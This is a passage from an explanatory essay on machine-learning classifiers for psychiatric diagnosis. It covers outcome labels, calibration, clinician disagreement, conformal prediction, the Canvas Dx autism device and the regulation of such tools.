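Coutts, Mena and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, also had some success predicting remission after three months. They trained one model on 594 Americans with established schizophrenia and another on 323 Europeans in their first episode of psychosis, then tested each on the other group. Balanced accuracy was 63.5% and 65.7%. This may have been an easier task than Chekroud and colleagues', because the patients varied more in how ill they were at the start, and those with mild symptoms need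 less improvement to reach remission.

For comparison, *Clinical prediction models in psychiatry*, a review of research up to 2020, found 308 models that predicted the onset, course or treatment of psychiatric disorders. Only about a fifth had been tested on an independent sample, and the review rated 94.5% of all the models at high risk of bias.

### What an outcome label records

Training on an outcome avoids the question of whether a diagnosis is valid, but the outcome still has to be defined. In the five trials in Chekroud and colleagues' study, the share of patients who count as improved depends heavily on the cut-off. All the patients had a diagnosis of schizophrenia, and the first two columns of percentages show how many improved by at least a quarter and by at least a half on the same symptom scale.

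| Trial | Patients | Improved by 25% | Improved by 50% | In remission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, first episode | 321 | 82% | 37% | 47% |
| Adults, chronic illness (1) | 430 | 48% | 20% | 30% |
| Adults, chronic illness (2) | 481 | 55% | 17% | 32% |
| Older adults | 99 | 32% | 7% | 24% |
| Teenagers | 182 | 26% | 7% | 32% |

Among the teenagers, 58 were in remission but only 47 had improved by 25%, so at least 11 were "in remission" without having "responded", presumably because their core symptoms were fairly mild to begin with. The choice between remission and response as the training label would determine whether a model learned to classify these patients as successes or failures.

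Improvement is also much harder to predict than severity. In the American group, Coutts and colleagues' model predicted how severe symptoms would be after three months with a correlation of 0.68, but the percentage change in symptoms with a correlation of only 0.15. The severity model relied partly on how ill patients were at the start, so much of its success reflects the tendency of very ill people to remain more ill than others. Change is closer to what a doctor wants to predict, but it is a difference between two ratings, which makes it less reliable in the same way as a difference between two response times.

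Even change during treatment includes improvement that would have happened without it. In the 18 trials that Hieronymus and colleagues analysed, 36.4% of patients on an antipsychotic were in remission after about four weeks, compared with 31.1% of those on a placebo. Most of the patients who recovered on the drug would probably have recovered without it. A model trained on remission therefore mainly learns to predict who will recover anyway, and a doctor can't use it to work out whom the drug will help. To predict whom a drug will help, researchers need data from patients randomly assigned to different treatments, and models that predict the difference in outcome between those treatments.

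These percentages leave out everyone who quit before the assessment, which was 28% of patients on a drug and 39% of those on a placebo. If all of them count as not in remission, the rates fall to 26% and 19%, and the gap grows from about 5 percentage points to 7. In ordinary care, people who disappear from the records may have recovered, moved away or become too ill to attend. A developer who drops them trains the model on an unrepresentative group, but labelling them all as recovered would mislabel those who are still ill.

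Relapse, hospital admission and suicide attempts look more objective than diagnoses. Two people reading the same record will agree that an admission happened and when, but the admission also depended on whether a bed was free, whether the patient had family at home and how cautious the doctor was. A model trained at a hospital with few beds would learn a different target from one trained at a hospital with many, just as the classifiers at the two imaginary clinics did. Records of suicide attempts leave out people who never sought medical help.

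Good care can also make patients' risk look lower than it would be without that care. Suppose that 40 of every 100 patients with a certain history would relapse without support, and that a clinic's weekly visits reduce this to 20. A model trained on the clinic's records would estimate these patients' risk at 20%. If another hospital uses the model to decide who needs weekly visits, the hospital may withhold them from the patients who would benefit most.

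Suicide attempts are also rare, so false alarms far outnumber correct warnings, as they do in screening ChatGPT conversations for signs of psychosis. If 1% of patients attempt suicide within a year, fewer than 4% of those flagged by a model with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity will make an attempt in that time. Such a model might still help a clinic decide which patients to telephone, but not which to admit against their will.

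The two 2025 studies of schizophrenia used data from trials that had already finished. Such data can show whether a model predicts an outcome, but not whether patients do better when their doctor sees the prediction. To test that, researchers would have to assign patients at random to ordinary care or to care guided by the model. If the model raised remission from 35% to 42%, they would need about 750 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Coutts and colleagues wrote that none of the many promising models for psychosis and other psychiatric disorders had yet reached the clinic. Their own models' predicted chances of remission were off by 16 to 18 percentage points on average, and accuracy differed by sex, ethnicity and medication, so the models would need adjusting before such a trial.

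### When a diagnosis is the right target

Sometimes the practical task is to predict a clinician's decision. Suppose a family doctor wants to know which children to refer to an autism clinic, and the clinic's diagnosis determines who gets extra help at school. The most useful number is the probability that the clinic will diagnose autism, which is what a classifier trained on the clinic's past diagnoses estimates. The doctor can use this estimate without believing that autism is a single condition.

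Van Oosterzee points out that treatments, insurance and nearly all psychiatric research are organized around the DSM. She means this as a criticism, but it is also a reason to predict DSM diagnoses as long as patients need a diagnosis to get care. Dukart and colleagues doubt that the categories match the biology, but they grant that the categories divide patients into a manageable number of groups for choosing treatment.

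For this purpose, the labels should come from the clinicians who will make the decision. A doctor who refers patients to the second of the two imaginary clinics should use the classifier trained there, even if the first clinic has a better concept of depression. The developer must also retrain the classifier when the criteria change.

Using the classifier can eventually distort the diagnoses it is trained to predict. If clinicians see a predicted 90% chance of autism before they meet the child, some will be more likely to diagnose it, and their diagnoses will become the labels for the next version. Agreement between the classifier and clinicians would then rise without any improvement in the predictions. A clinic can prevent this by hiding the prediction from the clinician for a random sample of children and using only those diagnoses to test and retrain the classifier. It should also assess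 some of the children it would otherwise turn away based on the classifier's prediction, to find out how many of them would receive the diagnosis.

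## How should a system express doubt about the category itself?

Suppose a classifier returns "major depression: 62%" for a patient. Her doctor could have four kinds of doubt about this result:

- doubt about the prediction: will this patient receive the label?
- doubt about agreement: would other clinicians make the same diagnosis?
- doubt about the definition: would another accepted definition of depression give a different answer?
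- doubt about the category: is "major depression" a sound way to divide people?

The 62% addresses only doubt about the prediction.

### What a calibrated 62% means

If the classifier is calibrated, about 62 of every 100 patients with a result of 62% receive the label. Two groups of patients, each with its own set of inputs, could both get this result. In the first group, all clinicians would diagnose depression in the same 62% of patients and rule it out in the rest, but the inputs don't show which patients are which. In the second, 62% of clinicians would diagnose depression in any given patient. The result is calibrated for both groups, even though two clinicians would always agree about a patient in the first group and would agree only 0.62² + 0.38² = 53% of the time in the second.

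A classifier can be well calibrated even if the category it predicts is not valid. Suppose "odd-date disorder" were defined as being born on an odd-numbered day of the month. Sixteen of the 31 days in January are odd, so a program that knew only that someone was born in January could give them a 52% chance of having the disorder and be well calibrated.

Many psychiatric models have not been checked for calibration, which is whether their predicted probabilities match how often patients receive the label. *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry* (Morgado, 2026) cites a review of diagnostic models based on brain scans in which no study had made this check. Without it, a doctor can't safely interpret a model's probability even as the chance that a patient would receive the label.

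### Training on the spread of opinion

When developers have several diagnoses for each patient, they often use the majority vote as the label, which discards the disagreement. If six out of ten clinicians diagnose depression in every patient with certain inputs, the majority label is always "depression", and the best possible classifier returns 100% for those inputs. If the developer instead uses the share of clinicians, 0.6, as the label in the cross-entropy loss, the best possible classifier returns 60%.

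Clinicians often have more than one diagnosis in mind. In *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023) used dermatologists' rankings of the possible skin conditions for each case. They gave a doctor's first choice a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, then divided each condition's total by the sum of all the weights.

The same method would work for psychiatric diagnoses. Suppose one clinician ranks depression first and bipolar disorder second, another lists only depression, and a third ranks bipolar disorder first and depression second. If a first choice counts as 1 and a second choice as 1/2, depression gets 2.5 and bipolar disorder gets 1.5, so their shares are 62.5% and 37.5%. These shares summarize the clinicians' opinions, and a different weight for second choices would change them.

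Training on shares still doesn't separate the two groups of patients described above, because the average share is 62% in both. To separate them, a developer could add a second output, trained to predict whether two clinicians agreed about each patient. As with labels, the best possible value for this output is the probability of agreement given the inputs, which is 100% for one group and 53% for the other. Training this output requires two independent diagnoses for many of the patients in the training data, and ordinary health records rarely have them.

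### Calibration with several unreliable raters

A developer who believes each patient has a true status may want a classifier to estimate the probability of that status rather than of a label. In the earlier example where 60% of a group had a condition but only 34% received the diagnosis, a classifier that correctly returned 60% would look badly calibrated against the labels.

Hanada and Futami correct for this by replacing each label with

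corrected label = (label − f) / (1 − m − f)

where the label is 1 or 0, and f and m are again the rates of false diagnoses and missed cases. In the example, f is 0.1 and m is 0.5, so a diagnosis becomes 2.25 and the absence of one becomes −0.25. The average over the group is 0.34 × 2.25 − 0.66 × 0.25 = 0.60, which matches the classifier. A developer who had adjusted the classifier to fit the raw labels would have made it worse.

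The correction requires the error rates, which researchers can estimate from several raters only under the assumptions about independent mistakes discussed earlier. Even with good estimates, Hanada and Futami's bound on the remaining error shrinks roughly with the cube root of the sample size, so halving the bound takes about eight times as many patients.

Hanada and Futami aim to calibrate predictions to one hidden yes-or-no outcome, and they contrast this with methods that model the spread of raters' judgements. The choice matters for a disputed diagnosis. The probability that a clinician would diagnose depression is meaningful whatever depression turns out to be, but if depression is a continuum, the corrected 60% refers to a boundary that exists only in the statistical model.

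### Conformal prediction

A system can also return a set of diagnoses instead of one. Conformal prediction is a method for choosing such sets so that they contain the reference answer at a guaranteed rate, such as 90%.

The developer needs some patients with known labels who were not used in training, say 99. For each one, the developer records the probability the classifier gave to the patient's actual label. For 90% coverage, the threshold is the tenth-lowest of these 99 probabilities. If it is 22%, the system returns every diagnosis with at least that probability. A new patient with 55% for depression, 30% for bipolar disorder, 10% for generalized anxiety and 5% for PTSD would get the set "depression or bipolar disorder".

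The guarantee holds even for a poor classifier, though its sets will be large. But the new patients must come from the same population as the 99, so the guarantee can fail at another hospital. The guarantee is also an average over patients. If the sets cover 95% of easy cases and 70% of difficult ones, and a fifth of cases are difficult, overall coverage is still 90%.

Stutz and colleagues studied what happens when experts disagree about the reference answer. If three out of five clinicians diagnose depression in every patient and the other two diagnose bipolar disorder, the majority vote is always depression. A system that returned only "depression" would then cover 100% of the voted labels but only 60% of the clinicians' opinions. In the skin data, Stutz and colleagues calibrated sets to cover 72% of the voted labels, but coverage fell short by 10% on average when they checked the sets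 against the experts' annotations.

Stutz and colleagues draw labels at random from the spread of opinion. With ten draws, the patient above would enter the calibration data ten times, about six times as "depression" and four times as "bipolar disorder", so the threshold reflects the disagreement. With several draws per patient and a 90% target, the proof guarantees only 80% coverage, although coverage in tests stayed close to the target. A single draw per patient keeps the 90% guarantee, but the result then depends heavily on which labels happen to be drawn. They also give a version with a guarantee close to 90%, which sets aside part of the calibration data for an extra correction. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that repeated copies of a patient break an assumption of the usual proof, and offers another method for this case.

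All of these guarantees concern the experts' combined opinion. Stutz and colleagues say this is the best anyone can hope for, since nobody observes labels from the true distribution. The developer also has to choose the list of possible answers in advance. A set containing depression and generalized anxiety could mean that the patient has one of the two, but the method gives the same set when many patients have both, or when the two diagnoses divide a single condition.

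### An autism device that can withhold an answer

The simplest way for a system to express doubt is to give no answer. Canvas Dx, the autism device that uses questionnaires and home videos, returns "positive", "negative" or "indeterminate".

*Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device* (Megerian, Dey and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of the device on 425 children aged 18 to 72 months whose carers or doctors were worried about their development. Some of the researchers worked for Cognoa, which makes the device. Specialists diagnosed the children using DSM-5 criteria.

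| Device result | Autism | Another condition | No condition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 63 | 15 | 0 | 78 |
| Indeterminate | 58 | 206 | 26 | 290 |
| Negative | 1 | 42 | 14 | 57 |

The device gave no answer for 68% of the children. Its sensitivity of 98.4% applies only to autistic children who got an answer. It identified 63 of the 122 autistic children, or 52%.

Megerian and colleagues warn that without the indeterminate option, sensitivity would fall to 51.6% and specificity to 18.5%. They calculated these figures by counting every indeterminate result as a mistake. The algorithm would presumably have classified some of those cases correctly, so the real decline would be smaller.

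The share of indeterminate results depends on how much error people choose to accept. The company and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agreed that more than 65% of positive results and more than 85% of negative results had to be correct. The developers then tuned the algorithm and its thresholds to stay above those minimums. Higher minimums would generally have produced more indeterminate results for the same children.

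The trial offers little sign that the device withholds an answer when specialists are also unsure. The diagnosing specialist was completely certain for 71% of autistic children with a positive result and 64% of those with an indeterminate result. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. Megerian and colleagues also point out that 91% of the indeterminate group had at least one neurodevelopmental or behavioural condition, but the rate was the same among all the children in the study.

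The specialists disagreed fairly often. A second specialist reviewed each case and reached the same conclusion as the first for 79% of children, which is a kappa of 0.5 if each diagnosed autism in about 30% of them. A third specialist decided the reference diagnosis for the remaining 21%, siding with the first specialist in 43% of those cases and the second in 57%. One specialist had also diagnosed autism in 5 of the 15 children whose positive results were counted as false.

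Later studies report fewer indeterminate results. *Digital Mental Health*, a review of authorized products, reports 37% among 254 cases in ordinary use. *Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool* (Resnik, Lane and Turnacioglu, 2026) reports six among 28 children, or 21%, in a specialist clinic. The manufacturer has changed the decision thresholds since the trial, and autism was more common in the specialist clinic (68% of children, compared with 29% in the trial), so the lower figures don't necessarily mean the device has become better at recognizing autism.

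The current version also sorts indeterminate results into low, moderate and high. According to Resnik and colleagues, 5%, 25% and 35% of the children in these groups had autism in the data used to develop the device. Giving the percentage would be clearer, because a parent who reads "high" could easily think that autism is likely, although about two-thirds of the children in that group didn't have it.

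An indeterminate result could be more informative if it came with a reason. The next step would be another video if the videos were too short, or a second opinion if specialists often disagree about similar children. Neither reason addresses whether autism is one condition, and a device that always gave an answer wouldn't address it either.

### Why the labels can't measure doubt about the category

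Statistics calculated only from inputs and labels cannot show whether a diagnosis is useful. These include accuracy, calibration, kappa, the size of conformal sets and the share of indeterminate results. Two countries could have patients with identical inputs and identical diagnoses, yet differ in what the diagnosis predicts. In one, people diagnosed with depression might tend to recover on a particular drug and have relatives with the same illness. In the other, the diagnosis might predict nothing about treatment, relatives or the future. Every one of these statistics would still be the same in both countries, because the inputs and labels are the same.

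Diagnostic labels often can't show whether a category has a sharp boundary, because clinicians can give the same diagnoses whether the condition is distinct or part of a continuum. Using several sets of labels helps a system express doubt about a category's definition, for example when a patient has depression according to a questionnaire but not an interview. It doesn't help express doubt about the category itself if all the sets follow the DSM.

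A panel of experts could estimate the probability that depression is a distinct condition, but their estimate would be a judgement based on outside evidence, and it would be the same for every patient. It also couldn't be combined with the classifier's result. If the experts said 50%, the patient's chance of receiving the label from a clinician would still be 62%, and multiplying the two would give 31%, which isn't the probability of anything useful.

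A system has to express doubt about the category in words, and these should be written by people who know the evidence from follow-up studies, treatment trials, family and genetic research, and searches for gaps between disorders. They should date the statement and update it when the evidence changes. Each diagnosis should have its own statement, since the case for schizophrenia as a valid category is stronger than the case for major depression.

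### A sample report

Here is how a report might look for an invented patient, a 34-year-old woman who has slept badly for two months. She scored 13 on the PHQ-9, with 3 for sleep, 2 each for low mood, fatigue and concentration, 1 each for loss of interest, appetite, guilt and restlessness, and 0 for thoughts of death.

| Part of the report | Result |
|---|---|
| Chance of the diagnosis | Out of 100 patients with similar records, about 62 received a diagnosis of major depression at this clinic. |
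| Expected agreement | Two clinicians who assessed her separately would agree about 58% of the time. |
| PHQ-9 total of 10 or more | Yes |
| PHQ-9 total of 14 or more | No |
| PHQ-9 scored like the DSM rule | No: four symptoms on more than half the days, where five are needed |
| Symptom scores | Depression 13 out of 27, anxiety 12 out of 21, poor sleep nearly every day |
| What the diagnosis predicts | People with this diagnosis have a raised risk of further episodes, and several treatments help many of them. |
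| What it doesn't predict | The diagnosis does not identify a cause or show which treatment will suit this patient. Researchers have not found a clear boundary between depression and milder low mood. |

The doctor can use the expected agreement to judge what kind of uncertainty lies behind the 62%. If every patient with a similar record split clinicians 62 to 38, agreement would be 53%, the lowest possible figure. At 58%, most of the uncertainty comes from clinicians' differing judgements, so more tests may not settle it. If agreement were 95%, a proper interview probably would.

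The three questionnaire results show doubt about the definition, since this patient's result changes between the usual cut-off of 10 and the stricter alternatives. Her symptom scores don't change with the cut-off, so the doctor can start treating her poor sleep straight away and track its progress, whichever definition the clinic prefers.

A clinic would need past diagnoses to produce the first row of such a report and repeat diagnoses to produce the second. For the questionnaire results, it would need only her answers. The last two rows would be the same for everyone with a possible diagnosis of depression, so the clinic could write them once and review them regularly.

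### How clinicians and patients understand such information

Experiments on simpler messages give some guidance about wording. The first row uses "62 out of 100" because people often find counts easier to reason with than percentages. In a 1998 experiment, the psychologists Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer asked 48 doctors to work out how likely a disease was after a positive test. The doctors got 10% of the answers right when given probabilities and 46% when given counts of patients.

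Patients may read more into a result than it contains. In 2014, Kemp, Lickel and Deacon gave students with a history of depression a fake biological test. They told some that a chemical imbalance had caused their symptoms, and others that it had not. Those told they had an imbalance blamed themselves no less than the others, but they were more pessimistic about recovering and considered drugs more credible than psychotherapy. A classifier's result, especially one based on a brain scan, could have a similar effect if patients take it as proof of a brain disease.

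Explanations don't reliably protect clinicians from bad advice. In a 2021 experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients, sometimes with recommendations attributed to a machine-learning system. The recommendations didn't significantly improve their choices overall, and wrong recommendations made them worse. Adding explanations didn't solve the problem, so a developer can't assume that a written warning about a disputed category will stop a doctor from relying on the classifier's score.

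None of these experiments tested a statement about whether a diagnosis is a sound category. Researchers could test such a statement directly by giving clinicians the same cases with and without the last row of the sample report, then comparing both their treatment choices and what they understood.

### What happens if the report leaves this out?

A precise percentage can make a category look more solid than it is, unless the system's output also states that the category is disputed. Steven Hyman, a former director of NIMH, warned in 2010 that psychiatrists and researchers had come to treat the DSM's provisional definitions as real things, a mistake called reification. Researchers recruited patients by diagnosis, so their studies had little chance of revealing better ways to group people. Someone reading "Depression: 62%" could make the same mistake, because it looks like a measurement of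 something inside the patient.

It may also lead people to treat a difference as a disorder. Morgado warns that a model can be very good at detecting that someone differs from the people in its training data without showing that anything is wrong with that person. For instance, a system that monitors movement and sleep might flag a night-shift worker. The DSM generally requires distress or impairment for a diagnosis, and the flag doesn't establish either.

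Classifying people also changes how they see themselves and behave, and these changes can eventually alter the classification. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this a looping effect. Someone who learns that a program has found probable autism may read about autism, come to see old habits as signs of it, and answer the next questionnaire differently. This can be a good thing, as it was for Pies's patients with bipolar disorder, but the new answers are no longer independent evidence that the first result was right.

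Doctors also respond to a system's results, and their diagnoses enter the records that train later models. Sohl, Linstead and colleagues (2025), in *Integration of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Autism Diagnostic Device*, followed 80 children whose doctors used Canvas Dx. The device gave 42 of them a positive or negative result, and the doctors' final diagnosis matched it every time. But the doctors made their diagnoses after seeing the result, so the match can't show how accurate the device was.

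This influence can also hide doubt about whether clinicians agree. Suppose clinicians are so unsure about certain patients that they might as well toss a coin, so two of them agree 50% of the time. If each clinician independently has a 40% chance of adopting the program's answer, both will adopt it for 16% of patients. Their agreement rises to 0.16 + 0.84 × 0.5 = 58%, although nobody has learned anything about the patients. A clinic can also avoid this by hiding some of the program's answers from its clinicians.

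### Could too much doubt do harm?

A doctor might object that a patient in distress needs help more than an explanation of why the diagnostic category is disputed. If the report makes the diagnosis sound arbitrary, the patient may refuse a treatment that works, or an insurer may refuse to pay for it. A child who is referred to a specialist because of the result can also face a long wait. At the specialist autism centres near the clinics in Sohl and colleagues' study, the typical wait for a first appointment was 180 to 264 days, depending on the child's age.

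The same study suggests that doubt doesn't have to cause delay. The device returned an indeterminate result for 38 of the 80 children, but their doctors, who had special training in diagnosing autism, still reached a decision about every child. The average time from enrolment to diagnosis was 39 days. Doctors without that training might have referred many of the 38. The study's doctors listed the limited usefulness of indeterminate results as a drawback, and four of the seven were unlikely to recommend relying on the device without further observation in those cases.

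In five experiments with 5,780 people in 2020, van der Bles and colleagues tested how trust changed when they added uncertainty to facts and numbers about subjects such as immigration. Trust fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words instead of numbers. This is only partly reassuring, because doubt about a category has to be in words, which is a reason to keep the statement short and specific. For example, "Researchers have not found a clear boundary" is more informative than "this diagnosis is controversial".

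The best protection is to separate the diagnosis from the decision to help. The patient in the sample report can get help with her sleep before anyone decides whether she has major depression, and a report can state this directly. Separating the two is harder when access to care depends on a diagnosis, as support at school often does for autism. In that case the report should put the chance of receiving the diagnosis first and keep doubt about the category from becoming a reason to refuse an assessment.

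### What regulators require

The US rule for devices that help diagnose autism in children came from the FDA's decision to authorize Canvas Dx (Federal Register, 2022). Developers must report sensitivity, specificity and the shares of positive and negative results that are correct, measured against "a reference method of diagnosis". They must also explain how they chose the cut-offs and state that the device is not a stand-alone diagnostic. The listed risks include false positives and false negatives, terms that only make sense if there is a correct answer, and the rule doesn't require developers to discuss whether autism is a sound category.

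A broader draft, FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), comes closer. It defines a reference standard as the "best available representative truth" for a patient's condition. Developers would describe the uncertainty in that standard and how they handle unclear cases. If the standard rests on clinicians' judgements, they would also report the number of clinicians, the information they had, and how much their judgements varied. This would cover doubt about whether clinicians agree and, if developers read "uncertainty" broadly, doubt about the definition of the condition.

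The draft is not binding, and FDA has listed a final version among the guidance it plans to issue. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027. In August 2026, FDA also asked for comments on how it should evaluate medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). These devices would include a language model that interviews patients and proposes diagnoses.

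The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems, which include many diagnostic devices, to use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. "Free of errors" is hard to interpret for a disputed diagnosis, because a label can follow the criteria exactly while the criteria themselves are in doubt. The Act also requires developers to state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent. To meet that requirement, a developer could state that the labels record clinicians' diagnoses under a particular edition of the DSM and don't establish that each diagnosis is a distinct condition.
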